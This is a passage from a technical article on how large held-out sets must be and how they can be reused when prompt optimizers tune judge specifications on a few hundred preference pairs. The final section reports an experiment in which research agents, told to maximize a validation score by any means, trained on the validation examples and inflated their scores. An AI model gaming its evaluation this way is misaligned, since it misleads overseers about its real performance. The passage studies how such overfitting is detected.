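With 64 examples, the audit removed the average bias and cut the typical error by almost two thirds. It took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the search used. But the average true gain in these runs was 6.2 points, so an error of 5.7 points was nearly as large as the gain being measured. An audit of this size can reveal that a reported gain of 20 points is really zero, but it can't show whether a specification improved by 3 points. Hu and Tang estimate that this would take a few hundred examples, which is consistent with the paired formula. For a disagreement rate near 18%,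 the formula gives an error of about 5.7 points once the random error in the 300 comparison examples is included.

They also tried to correct the reported gain using the optimizer's logs, without new examples. They reduced each adopted rewrite's lead over the other rewrites in its round by the share they estimated to be luck. This almost eliminated the average bias, but the typical error was still 10.7 points, no better than with a 16-example audit.

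A small audit can be less accurate than the score it checks. In runs with 256 selection examples, the gain measured on the selection set was too high by 1.8 points on average. Its typical error was 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for the 64-example audit. A team that has used a large selection set therefore needs a large held-out set as well, or it will replace a small bias with a larger random error.

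### Dividing a few hundred pairs

Each held-out pair is one the optimizer can't use. Common advice is to give most of the data to the search. DSPy's suggested 20/80 split covers only training and validation. DSPy also recommends a held-out test set but doesn't say how large it should be. For MIPROv2 runs of 40 or more trials, its optimizer guide suggests 200 or more examples "to prevent overfitting".

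Fang and colleagues suggest using 10–20% of the labelled data to explore prompts, 40–60% to choose among a fixed list of candidates, and 20–30% for a final test of the winner. Researchers may read errors and rewrite prompts freely in the first stage, but they freeze the list before the second stage and change nothing after seeing that stage's results. With 500 pairs, a 30% share gives the final test 150 pairs, which is enough to detect a 10-point gain at a 20% disagreement rate, but not a much smaller gain.

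The selection model can also be used to compare other ways of dividing the data. Suppose a team has 500 labelled pairs and gives 50 to the proposing model as feedback. It then chooses among 16 rewrites whose true gains have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the individual error is 3 points on 100 pairs, as in the earlier example. The table shows the chosen rewrite's true lead over the average rewrite, and the smallest gain over the old specification that the test would detect with 80% power at a 20% disagreement rate.

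| Selection pairs | Held-out pairs | True lead of the chosen rewrite | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 100 | 6.6 points | 12.1 points |
| 250 | 200 | 6.4 points | 8.7 points |
| 200 | 250 | 6.2 points | 7.8 points |
| 150 | 300 | 6.0 points | 7.1 points |
| 50 | 400 | 4.8 points | 6.2 points |

Moving 200 pairs from selection to testing (from the first row to the fourth) lowers real quality by about half a point, but it also lowers the smallest detectable gain by 5 points. The quality of the choice falls faster below about 150 selection pairs. Splitting the pairs into 50 for feedback, 200 for selection and 250 for testing is therefore reasonable, and it gives testing a much larger share than the usual advice does. A smaller selection set also reduces computation, because the optimizer repeatedly scores candidates on it.

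Even this division may not show whether the chosen rewrite is better than the old specification. If the average rewrite is as good as the old specification, the chosen one gains about 6.2 points, and a test on 250 pairs will detect a gain of that size only about 60% of the time.

A team that hasn't yet bought its last 250 labels can detect much smaller gains by using them only on disagreements. At a 20% disagreement rate, 250 labels cover the disagreements in 1,250 fresh pairs. The smallest detectable gain falls from 7.8 points to 3.5, and the test would almost certainly detect a gain of 6.2. The judge model has to make 2,500 choices, two for each pair, but these usually cost far less than the human labels they save.

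The pairs in the selection set don't have to be chosen at random. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Performance-Guided Evaluation Data Selection for Effective Prompt Optimization*, picked 20 examples to cover different kinds of input and replaced redundant ones during the search. Compared with the best alternative selection method, this raised accuracy by 1.6% to 3.1% and made results at least 50% more stable. The held-out set, however, should be a random sample of the requests the team cares about, because a set chosen for variety would give unusual requests too much weight.

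The team should also search for repeated text before splitting the data. Hu and Tang split their examples by identification number and later found 12 TREC questions that appeared word for word in both the held-out set and the pool that supplied the other sets. Removing them did not change the main results, but 12 repeats would distort results more in a held-out set of 100 examples than in one of 600.

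## Can the same held-out set be used more than once?

After seeing a held-out score, a team often wants to revise the specification and test it again on the same pairs. Those pairs are then no longer strictly held out. Since 2014, computer scientists have studied how much harm this reuse does and whether revealing less of the held-out score can prevent it.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows how misleading scores on a reused held-out set can become. Someone who knows nothing about the labels submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and submits their majority vote. The kept sets tend to match the held-out labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages into a higher score.

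On 200 preference pairs, the score of a random guess has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the guesses that score above 50% average about 53%. If the attacker starts with 50 guesses, the majority vote of those that score above 50% will score about 61%. With 200 guesses it will score about 71%, although it is still right on only 50% of new pairs. Picking the best of 200 random guesses would give only about 60%, so adaptive reuse can inflate a score much more than choosing from a fixed list.

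An optimizer that combines principles because each scored well on the same pairs is doing something similar to guessing at random. This may be partly why the majority votes in Clifford and colleagues' tests did so much worse on test pairs than on training pairs.

### How many pairs do k questions need?

The theory treats each scoring of a specification as a question about the whole population of pairs. An answer is accurate if it falls within a tolerance α of the true agreement. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) compares how many examples it takes to answer k such questions accurately. The table leaves out constants and smaller logarithmic factors.

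| How the team asks and answers | Examples needed | With k = 50, relative to 1/α² |
|---|---|---|
| Questions fixed in advance, exact scores | log k / α² | 3.9 |
| Adaptive questions, scores with added noise | √k / α² | 7.1 |
| Adaptive questions, exact scores | k / α² | 50 |
| Fresh examples for every question | k / α² | 50 |

Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019) calculated explicit accuracy guarantees in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* and found that adding noise to answers often gives no better guarantee than splitting the data. For 50 adaptive questions on 5,000 examples, their theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that all the noisy answers are within 22 points of the true values. Giving each question its own 100 examples lowers that bound to 19.5 points. Fixing all 50 questions in advance and using all 5,000 examples for each would lower it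 to 2.8 points.

With 500 adaptive questions on the same 5,000 examples, noise would win by 38 points to 70, but neither guarantee is any use.

### Differential privacy

Noise helps because it limits how much any one example can influence the answers. *Differential privacy* makes this precise. Cryptographers developed it so that organizations could publish statistics about a group without exposing any member of it. A randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one example, and any set O of possible outputs,

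P[M(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × P[M(S′) ∈ O] + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing one preference pair can multiply the chance of any output by at most 1.105.

A short argument shows why a private procedure can't overfit much. Suppose it reads n pairs and outputs a specification, and take one of those pairs. Imagine replacing that pair with a fresh one before the procedure runs. The specification it then chooses has had no contact with the original pair, so on average it matches that pair's label at its true agreement rate. In the real run, the chance of a match can be at most e^ε times as high. The same holds for every pair, so when δ = 0,

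average score on the sample ≤ e^ε × average true agreement

If the true agreement averages 65%, the sample score can average at most 71.8% with ε = 0.1, and at most 65.7% with ε = 0.01. The procedure could exploit an odd label only by choosing some specification much more often when that label is present, which the definition rules out.

The usual way to make a score private is to add noise from a Laplace distribution with scale b, whose density falls by a factor of e for every distance b from its centre. Changing one of n pairs moves the score by at most 1/n. This changes the density of the noisy score at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/(nb)), so ε = 1/(nb). With 200 pairs and ε = 0.1, b is 5 percentage points.

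Differential privacy has two properties that make it useful for a search. First, anything computed only from a private output is also private, so a language model can use the noisy scores in any way without weakening the guarantee. The guarantee no longer holds if the model also reads the held-out examples. Second, the total privacy loss is at most the sum of the individual losses, even when each question depends on earlier answers. For example, fifty answers with ε = 0.002 each have a total ε of at most 0.1.

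With 200 pairs, ε = 0.002 requires noise with a scale of 250 percentage points. A more careful calculation, which allows a small δ, makes the total grow roughly with the square root of the number of answers, hence the √k in the table. With δ = 0.001, this reduces the scale to about 130 points, which is still too much for a number between 0 and 100. With 50,000 pairs, about half a point of noise would be enough.

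### Thresholdout

The team may not need most of those answers. If a specification scores about the same on the selection set and the held-out set, the team can use the selection-set score without learning anything more about the held-out pairs. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) builds *Thresholdout* on this idea. The method takes a training set that the analyst can use freely, a held-out set, a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget B. For each specification, it works as follows.

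1. **Compare.** Compute the specification's average score on both sets and take the difference.
2. **Add noise.** Compare that difference with T plus random noise, so that the outcome never depends heavily on one held-out example.
3. **Answer.** If the difference is below the noisy threshold, return the training score. If it is above, return the held-out score plus fresh noise.
4. **Charge.** Each time the difference is above the threshold, reduce B by one and draw new noise for the threshold. When B reaches zero, stop answering.

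Suppose T is 4 points. A specification that scores 72% on the training set and 70% on the held-out set will probably get the answer 72%, and the budget will not change. One that scores 78% and 69% will probably get an answer near 69%, and the budget will fall by one. Answers that don't reduce the budget reveal so little about the held-out set that their number can grow exponentially with the set's size.

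Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on data whose attributes had no real relationship to the label. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss. Their simulated analyst selected attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, kept the 500 with the strongest training correlations, and used a vote of those attributes to predict the label.

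No classifier can be right more than half the time on such data. With an ordinary held-out set, measured accuracy averaged over 63% on both sets across 100 repetitions. The held-out score did not reveal the overfitting because the analyst had already used that set to choose the attributes. When the analyst used Thresholdout for the same checks, the final classifier scored close to 50% on the held-out set. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes did correlate with the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout.

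The experiment used less noise than the proof requires. Dwork and colleagues say the values in their proof aren't meant for direct use. Their theorem requires about 9 million held-out examples to answer 50 questions to within 10 points, with a budget of seven and 95% confidence.

Small samples cause a second problem. Suppose a team uses 100 selection pairs and 100 held-out pairs, and tests a specification that nobody has fitted to either set. With 65% true agreement, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of 6.7 points, so the difference will exceed a 4-point threshold more than half the time by chance, even before Thresholdout adds noise. A budget of seven would run out after about a dozen specifications. The team could raise the threshold to 15 points, but then Thresholdout would miss most of the overstatement that prompt optimizers produce.

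In Rogers and colleagues' own method, *Guess and Check*, the analyst supplies a guess and a margin of error for each question. These can come from any source, such as a score on other data. The method approves the guess if it is close enough to the score on a held-out set. Otherwise, it returns a rounded held-out score and makes later checks stricter. Rogers and colleagues report that good guesses give margins orders of magnitude tighter than the worst-case bounds.

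The margin for approving a guess must be at least as large as the uncertainty of the held-out score, even if the guess is perfect. With 200 held-out pairs, that uncertainty is about 11 points for the first question, by Hoeffding's inequality and the rule for dividing up the allowed error. It grows to about 18 points by the fiftieth question if every guess passes.

### What no method can do

*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no method that runs in a reasonable time can use n examples to answer more than about n³ adaptive questions accurately for every possible analyst. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to about n². Differentially private methods can already answer nearly that many, so a better method could do little to improve how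 the number of questions grows with n.

Both proofs construct an analyst who recovers the hidden examples. In Hardt and Ullman's version, the analyst works in rounds of about n² questions, and each round exposes one example. The questions come from a fingerprinting code, originally designed to trace pirated copies of a film or program to the customers who leaked them. Once the analyst has recovered nearly all the examples, they can easily write a question whose answer on the sample is badly wrong.

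The analyst in these proofs is a very unusual one. It knows the true distribution of the data and lacks only the particular sample, whereas a team that knew everyone's preferences would have no need for a preference dataset. The proofs also assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography rests on this assumption. (Both papers prove a version without it for examples that contain a great deal of information.)

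A prompt optimizer rarely scores more than a few hundred candidates, which is far below Steinke and Ullman's limit, since n² is 40,000 for 200 pairs. In practice, a small preference dataset is hard to reuse because 200 pairs give imprecise estimates even when used only once, and the known methods of protecting against overfitting add more imprecision.

### The Ladder

A search for the best specification only has to track the best candidate so far and its score, so the other candidates don't need accurate scores. Blum and Hardt's Ladder uses this to release much less information about the held-out set than reporting every score would. They designed it for machine learning competitions, where entrants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard.

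The Ladder stores the best score it has released. If a new submission beats that score by more than a fixed step, the Ladder releases the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it releases the old score again, so the entrant learns only that the submission didn't improve on it by more than the step.

Blum and Hardt prove the Ladder's accuracy by counting. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a step of 0.05 allows at most about 20 improvements, however many submissions there are. A list of when the improvements happened and what the new scores were records everything an entrant has learned. Relatively few such lists are possible, and each leads to a fixed submission, so Hoeffding's inequality can bound the error for all of them at once. With the best choice of step, the error after k submissions is at most proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, the voting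 attack can produce an error proportional to √(k/n).

They ran the attack on 4,000 random labels. An ordinary leaderboard's error grew rapidly with the number of submissions, but the Ladder's stayed close to the error expected from picking the best of k fixed guesses. The version they tested requires each improvement to exceed one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best, rather than a fixed step.

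Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a competition hosted on the website Kaggle. The Ladder's rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, and the differences were not statistically significant. However, there had been little overfitting to prevent. Blum and Hardt suggest this is because people who use a held-out set only to check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best are already following the Ladder's rule.

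The formal guarantee is much too weak for preference data. For 50 submissions and 200 examples, the proven bound on the error is more than 50 points, even with the best choice of step. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the rate from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4) by adding randomness. Running several searches against one held-out set weakens the guarantee further. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds. A team with five optimizers, each with its own Ladder on the same pairs, is like a competitor with five accounts.

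### Telling the optimizer only whether it improved

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) replaces the Ladder's score with one bit, which tells a research agent whether the model it submitted beat the best so far. The experimenters also set limits in advance on the number of submissions and the number of improvements, and the search ends when it reaches either limit.

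To see why this helps, hold the agent's training data and random choices fixed. Everything it does then depends only on the string of yes and no answers. The first submission always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. With at most 50 submissions, the second through seventh improvements can fall anywhere among the other 49, which gives 13,983,816 possible strings. The seventh improvement must therefore be one of about 14 million models, and which string leads to which model doesn't depend on the validation data. In general, the jth improvement is one of N = C(T − 1, j − 1) possible models, where T is the maximum number of submissions and C counts the combinations. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

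margin of error = √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n))

where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the chance of error allowed for that improvement. For 95% confidence in all seven improvements at once, δ is 0.05/7. The table gives the margin in percentage points.

| Validation examples | 1st improvement | 2nd | 4th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11.9 | 15.4 | 19.7 | 23.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 8.8 | 10.5 |
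| 5,000 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.7 |

Fourteen million possibilities only about double the margin, because the margin grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number. With 5,000 examples, the guarantee is still useful at the seventh improvement. With 200 examples, a specification that appears to have 75% agreement after seven improvements could have a true agreement anywhere from about 51% to 99%.

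For accuracy and other yes-or-no measures, a more exact calculation gives narrower margins when the rate is close to 0% or 100%. At 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, an image classification task, it reduced the margin from 4.7 points to 2.5. At 66% accuracy on ImageNet, a harder task, it reduced the margin only from 2.1 points to 2.0. Agreement with human preferences is usually closer to the ImageNet case.

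Bertran and colleagues tested one-bit feedback on eight datasets covering census and gene data, images, language modelling and human preferences. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote training code, trained a model, submitted it and decided what to try next. Some agents saw the numerical validation score and others saw only the one bit, with three runs each per dataset. On all eight datasets, the agents with one-bit feedback did as well as the others or slightly better on held-out data. On the five classification tasks, the final validation and held-out accuracies differed by at most 1.9 points, well within the guaranteed margins.

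On one of the datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference pairs, the agents trained a model to predict which response people preferred. The measure was log-loss, which has no upper limit, so the guarantee doesn't apply there. But the result suggests that a search on preference data can work without exact scores.

The experiment doesn't show that one-bit feedback prevented overfitting, because the agents with full scores didn't overfit either. Every validation set had at least 5,000 examples, and few searches overfit a set that large. The agents were also designing training methods, whose scores often differ by several points. Rewrites of a competent prompt tend to differ by less, and on a small validation set, a yes or no answer about whether one rewrite beats another is mostly noise.

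The guarantee has conditions that a prompt optimizer could easily break. The proposing model can't read the validation cases that a specification got wrong, only those in a separate feedback set. The team can't raise the limits on submissions or improvements halfway through. And the language model must not have seen the validation labels during its own training, which is hard to rule out for public preference datasets. (The same paper also compressed the agents' winning strategies into very short prompts, as another way to limit what they could carry from the validation data.)

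### Pass or fail

Often a team wants only one specification that is better than the current one, and will stop when it finds it. Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) propose a simple method for this situation in *The Generic Holdout*. The analyst explores one part of the data freely and tests each idea on the held-out part, but learns only whether the idea passed.

Before the first pass, every answer is "fail", so the answers carry no information about the held-out data. The analyst has proposed the same ideas they would have proposed if told to expect only failures. That list doesn't depend on the held-out data, so ordinary statistics for a fixed list apply, even though the analyst wrote it one idea at a time. Nakkiran and Błasiok say that the mathematics isn't new. SparseValidate, a second method from Dwork and colleagues, works in almost the same way, except that its budget counts failures instead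 of passes. For prompt optimization, it makes more sense to count passes, because most rewrites of a decent specification don't improve it.

The number of failed attempts a held-out set can support grows exponentially with its size. Suppose a specification passes if its held-out agreement is at least 75%, and the team wants at most a 5% risk of passing any specification whose true agreement is 65% or less. By Hoeffding's inequality, 200 held-out pairs support only two attempts, while 1,000 pairs support about 24 million.

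A paired comparison with the old specification is more efficient. To keep the overall risk at 5%, a team that allows itself m attempts can test each one at a level of 5%/m. With a 20% disagreement rate and 80% power, the number of pairs it needs is:

| Attempts allowed | To detect a 10-point gain | To detect a 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 620 |
| 10 | 250 | 1,050 |
| 50 | 320 | 1,350 |

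Fifty attempts therefore require only about twice as many pairs as one attempt. (Sequential tests are another option when candidates or labels arrive over time.) A pass shows that the new specification is better, but the winner's curse still inflates the gain measured on the same pairs. Nakkiran and Błasiok advise keeping a second, small held-out set to measure the gain of any specification that passes.

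### Reusing a few hundred preference pairs

The next table compares these options for a team that has 200 held-out pairs and wants to score up to 50 specifications. It gives the guaranteed margin of error in percentage points, at 95% confidence for all the answers together.

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Score one finished specification once | 9.6 |
| Score 50 specifications fixed in advance | 13.8 |
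| One-bit feedback, at most seven improvements | 11.9 to 23.5 |
| The original Ladder | More than 50 |
| Four fresh pairs for each specification | 97 |
| Noisy scores for every specification | More than 100 |

With a held-out set this small, adding noise to protect the pairs makes the answers useless. Thresholdout isn't in the table because its theorem gives no guarantee with so few pairs. The methods that help restrict what the team learns without distorting it, either by fixing the list of candidates in advance or by giving only yes or no answers. They take almost no effort to run, since a script can compare the scores and print one word.

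These guarantees hold against any possible search, including one designed to defeat them, and ordinary reuse does much less harm than they allow for. In Hu and Tang's runs, an optimizer that used the same 256 examples for 20 rounds inflated the score by 1 to 5 points, compared with a guaranteed margin of about 20. A held-out set is still usable after a team has looked at its score two or three times, but the team should report how often it looked and shouldn't treat a gain of a few points as established.

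A team with 200 held-out pairs is often better off reusing half of them and saving the rest. It can check candidates against the first 100 as often as it likes, then score the winner once on the other 100. At 65% agreement, the usual 95% interval for that final score is about 9 points either way, less than half the margin guaranteed after seven one-bit improvements on all 200. The interval is valid no matter how the team used the first 100.

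Preference comparisons on fresh data also need fewer labels than the theory implies, because only the disagreements have to be labelled. Suppose a team makes five attempts at a 10-point gain and tests each at the 1% level. Each test takes about 220 pairs, but at a 20% disagreement rate only about 44 of them need labels. Five tests on new pairs would therefore need about 220 labels, as many as it takes to label one reusable set in full. If new requests and responses are easy to collect, the team can run all five tests without reusing any held-out pair.

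## Do short natural-language prompts overfit less than their search suggests?

The guarantees for a reused held-out set are very weak for 200 pairs. A more optimistic argument is that an optimizer may read hundreds of scores, but it returns only a short piece of ordinary English. A rule such as "prefer answers that get to the steps quickly" seems too short to encode the quirks of 100 particular pairs. If the final text carries little information about the selection set, its score on that set can't be badly inflated, however long the search took.

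### Reused benchmarks

The best evidence for this view comes from machine learning benchmarks. For years, researchers have scored new models on the same public test sets and built on whatever did well, which should have made the scores unreliable. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by closely following the original procedures. Models were less accurate on the new images but ranked in nearly the same order. Each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one, whereas gains due to luck would have shrunk. Recht and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to slightly harder images. An earlier version of the study, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), also found that tuning models on the test set had not caused overfitting.

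Bertran and colleagues cite similar evidence from Roelofs and colleagues (2019), who compared public leaderboards with final rankings on separate data in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

One explanation is that the competing models are very similar. Mania and colleagues (2019) proved that reusing a test set does less harm when models mostly make the same predictions, because there are then fewer distinct candidates to choose among. The earlier calculation with correlated errors showed the same benefit for rewrites of one specification. Feldman and colleagues (2019) offer another explanation, showing that reuse can bias a score less when a task has many possible answers. That doesn't help with preference data, because a preference pair has only two possible answers.

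Bertran and colleagues favour a third explanation, that successful strategies have short descriptions. It should apply especially well to prompts, and it leads to a bound that a team can calculate.

### Counting the possible texts

The *description length* of a specification is the amount of information needed to state it to someone who hasn't seen the data. The counting argument behind the one-bit margins turns it into a bound. If the search must end with one of M texts fixed in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the returned text's score on n pairs misses its true agreement by no more than this margin:

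margin of error = √(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

The M texts could be all strings of up to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), since nobody has to write them down.

Bertran and colleagues bound the number of possible prompts, M, by counting token strings. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are at most V^(B+1) strings of up to B tokens. For 50,000 tokens and a limit of 32, this bound gives an ln M of 33 × 10.8, or 357 nats. With 200 pairs and 95% confidence, the margin is √((357 + 3.7)/400), or about 95 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful. It falls to 19 points with 5,000 pairs and 6 points with 50,000.

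A text that looks short to a reader is therefore long relative to a dataset of 200 pairs. A margin of 20 points would allow only about 12 nats, little more than one token. There are more strings of 13 tokens than the 2²⁰⁰ possible patterns of 200 labels, so 13 tokens could in principle record every label in the dataset if the judge model could decode them.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove that a language model can exist in which every possible sample of examples has its own prompt, which makes the model answer correctly on that sample and wrongly elsewhere. By their formula, 93 tokens are enough for 200 examples, and a page of instructions from GEPA is several times longer. With 95% probability, a 93-token prompt exists that scores at least 95 points higher on the sample than on the whole population.

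Real judge models aren't lookup tables, so this result is weak evidence of how much an ordinary prompt will overfit. But it shows that no guarantee based only on prompt length can do much better. Yu and colleagues prove that a guarantee covering every model and every kind of data requires the number of examples to grow roughly in proportion to the prompt's length.

### Charging a prompt for its improbability

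Almost all of the strings in that count are gibberish that no optimizer would return. *PAC-Bayes* bounds take advantage of this by charging a text less if it was likely to be written anyway. Before looking at the labelled pairs, the team chooses a language model that assigns a probability P(h) to every text h. This distribution is called the prior. The previous bound divided the allowed risk δ equally among all the texts. The new one gives text h the share P(h) × δ, and these shares add up to at most δ because the probabilities add up to at most 1. By the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, the score of h then exceeds its true agreement by at most

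margin for h = √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

The usual PAC-Bayes theorems also cover a prompt drawn at random, and they cost a few nats more.

Using a language model's probabilities instead of a uniform count can make the margin much smaller. In an experiment on detecting hate speech, described below, a 30-word question had a negative log-probability of 83 nats under a language model that was given the topic. With 200 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 46 points, about half of what the uniform count gives for a text of that length. The question "Is this hate speech?" had a negative log-probability of only 17 nats, which gives a margin of 23 points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would still take about 4,100 examples, compared with 600 for a text fixed in advance.

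Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) introduced this way of bounding a prompt's error in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*. They worked with CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. To extend a description, their search tried each of CLIP's 49,408 tokens and kept the one that gave the highest training accuracy. They described the search as imitating "an overeager prompt engineer". They took the prior from the language model LLaMA-7B.

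With large datasets, the bounds were tight. For handwritten descriptions of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the training error was 24.3% and the test error was 25.6%. The PAC-Bayes bound was 31.9%, compared with 44.8% for the bound from the uniform count. Akinwande and colleagues also randomly changed some of the CIFAR-10 training labels. As more labels were changed, training and test accuracy fell together, which suggests that the search couldn't find descriptions that fit the false labels. Conventional neural networks, by contrast, can learn random labels.

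The same search did overfit when it had less data. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the error was 2.3% in training and 2.8% on the test set. With only 200 images, 20 per class, it was 2.0% in training and 13.8% on the test set. Inflation rose from half a point to almost 12 points, even though the descriptions were still short and the language model's prior was the same. With 200 images, the PAC-Bayes bound on the error was 63%, and the uniform count gave a bound of 168%, which is uninformative because error can't exceed 100%.

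This kind of bound is also a poor way to compare methods. A standard classifier trained on CLIP's features from the same 200 images was much more accurate than the prompts, with a test error of 3.8%, but its bound was 259% because it takes far more information to describe.

### A certified error for a hate-speech prompt

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried to obtain useful bounds from at most 160 examples. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to decide whether online comments were hate speech. They lowered the penalty for each prompt by giving the prior a short introduction, which said that a prompt for hate speech detection would follow. The introduction makes a sensible question about hate speech much more probable under the prior.

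They then ran ProTeGi, the optimizer that writes criticism of the current prompt, to minimize the bound instead of the training error. The table compares the resulting prompt with a handwritten prompt and one optimized only for accuracy. The certified error is the bound at 90% confidence, calculated as if each prompt had been scored on 160 examples.

| Prompt | Training error | Test error | Certified error |
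|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten: "Does this input contain hate speech?" | 17.5% | 14.5% | 64.4% |
| Optimized for accuracy: a 30-word question listing race, religion and so on | 8.7% | 14.1% | 95.3% |
| Optimized for the bound: "Is this hate speech?" | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% |

(The certified errors match the formula in the paper only if its last term is halved. The full formula gives about 61% for the last prompt. But a tighter version of the theorem gives about 37% from the same inputs, so 46.8% is still a valid limit.)

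The long prompt shows the pattern the optimistic argument predicts. It had half the training error of the handwritten prompt but almost the same test error. The short prompt had a higher training error and a lower test error. This is encouraging, but the 95% intervals for all the test errors overlap, so the short prompt may not really be better.

A certified error of 46.8% is barely better than a coin toss, and Madras and colleagues acknowledge that the bound isn't low enough to be useful on its own. Applying the theorem to 160 examples provided about as much assurance as testing the prompt on ten held-out examples would. If a team tested a prompt with a true error of 11.2% on ten such examples, Hoeffding's inequality would add 34 points to the measured error at 90% confidence, for a certified error of about 45% on average.

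Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) make this comparison directly in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, though they trained judge models rather than optimizing prompts. The judges learned to classify responses as safe or unsafe through very small weight changes, which could be compressed to as little as 80 bits for a model with 8 billion parameters. With 792 examples, they certified that a smaller judge's error was at most 39.4%, and its test error was 20.4%. On that dataset, a plain held-out bound became tighter once they set aside about 10% of the examples, or roughly 80.

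One advantage of PAC-Bayes bounds is that every example can both guide the search and support the guarantee. The bounds might also help an optimizer choose a better text by penalizing improbable wording, but the evidence for this is mixed. Akinwande and colleagues found that the prompts with the best bounds usually had the best test accuracy. In Lamb and colleagues' comparison over four datasets, the average test error was 21.7% when choosing the judge with the tightest certificate and 20.9% when choosing the one with the lowest error on a 10% validation split.

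### Drawing the specification at random

A search can also reduce the charge by not committing fully to the winner. Li and Long propose a rule that draws a candidate at random, with better odds for those that made fewer errors on the selection set. If all candidates start with equal odds, a candidate with error rate r gets a weight of e^(−λr). A large λ makes the rule almost always choose the winner, while λ = 0 ignores the scores. With at least 1 − δ probability, the average true error under these odds is at most

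average selection-set error + (D + ln(1/δ))/λ + λ/(8k)

where k is the number of examples. D measures how far the odds have moved from equality. It is zero if they haven't moved and ln M if the rule always chooses one of M candidates.

Li and Long tested the rule with 64 prompt recipes on Banking77, which involves sorting bank customers' messages. Each recipe combined one of four instructions with a way of finding and arranging worked examples. With 64 messages, their formula for λ gives about 60, so the rule drew a recipe about 39% as often as one that made one fewer error. Always choosing the best-scoring recipe would carry a penalty of ln 64, or 4.2 nats. With Qwen2.5-7B, the random rule's penalty averaged 1.3 nats.

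Without worked examples, that model got 37.3% of messages wrong. Using only the 64 messages in the selection data, the theorem certified an average error of at most 29.2% for the random rule and an error of at most 32.4% for the top-scoring recipe. Both bounds guarantee an improvement over using no examples. In repeated draws of 64 messages, the random rule's bound was below 37.3% more than 99% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini needed 128 messages to reach the same reliability.

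They were possible because the improvement was so large. The chosen recipe's real error was only about 11%, so the certificate could exceed it by 18 points and still show that the recipe helped. Li and Long note that their certificates are about ten times wider than the average gap they observed. A specification that starts out competent usually has only a few points to gain. With 200 preference pairs, the certificate for even a rule that takes 1.3 nats to encode would be about 10 points above the measured error, which is too wide to show such a small gain.

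The random draw strengthens the guarantee without noticeably improving the specification, since the random rule and the top-scoring recipe had error rates within one point of each other on held-out messages. The guarantee applies to the average over draws, so Li and Long have the system draw a new recipe for each request. This is reasonable for sorting messages, but it wouldn't work for a team that wants to publish one list of principles.

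### Can 32 tokens reproduce the result?

Bertran and colleagues tested the description-length explanation on their eight datasets, using research agents that saw full validation scores. Whenever an agent set a new best score, a second agent read the record of its work and summarized the method in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A third agent received only this summary and the training data, so information from the validation scores could reach it only through the summary.

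The eight tasks produced 41 of these record-setting checkpoints. With 32-token summaries, the fresh agents matched the original validation score at 38 of them, including all four for a model that predicts human preferences. The 64-token summaries did equally well. One language-model training method maintained its performance when compressed to 16 tokens, but its performance dropped sharply at 8.

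The criterion for a match was generous, because a fresh agent could score up to 5% worse in relative terms. At 70% accuracy that is 3.5 points, as much as many optimized prompts gain. Some checkpoints were also easy to match. On the six tasks where Bertran and colleagues tried a blank summary, the fresh agents did about as well as the original agent's first checkpoint. But none of them came close to the later checkpoints with a blank summary, so the real summaries carried useful information.

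To try to make the explanation fail, they then gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. For several tasks, they also made the validation set much smaller. The agents soon began training on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. Fresh agents working from 128-token summaries failed to reproduce the validation score at all 38 of these checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64. Checking for this failure therefore detected every overfitted result, with a false alarm rate of 9%.

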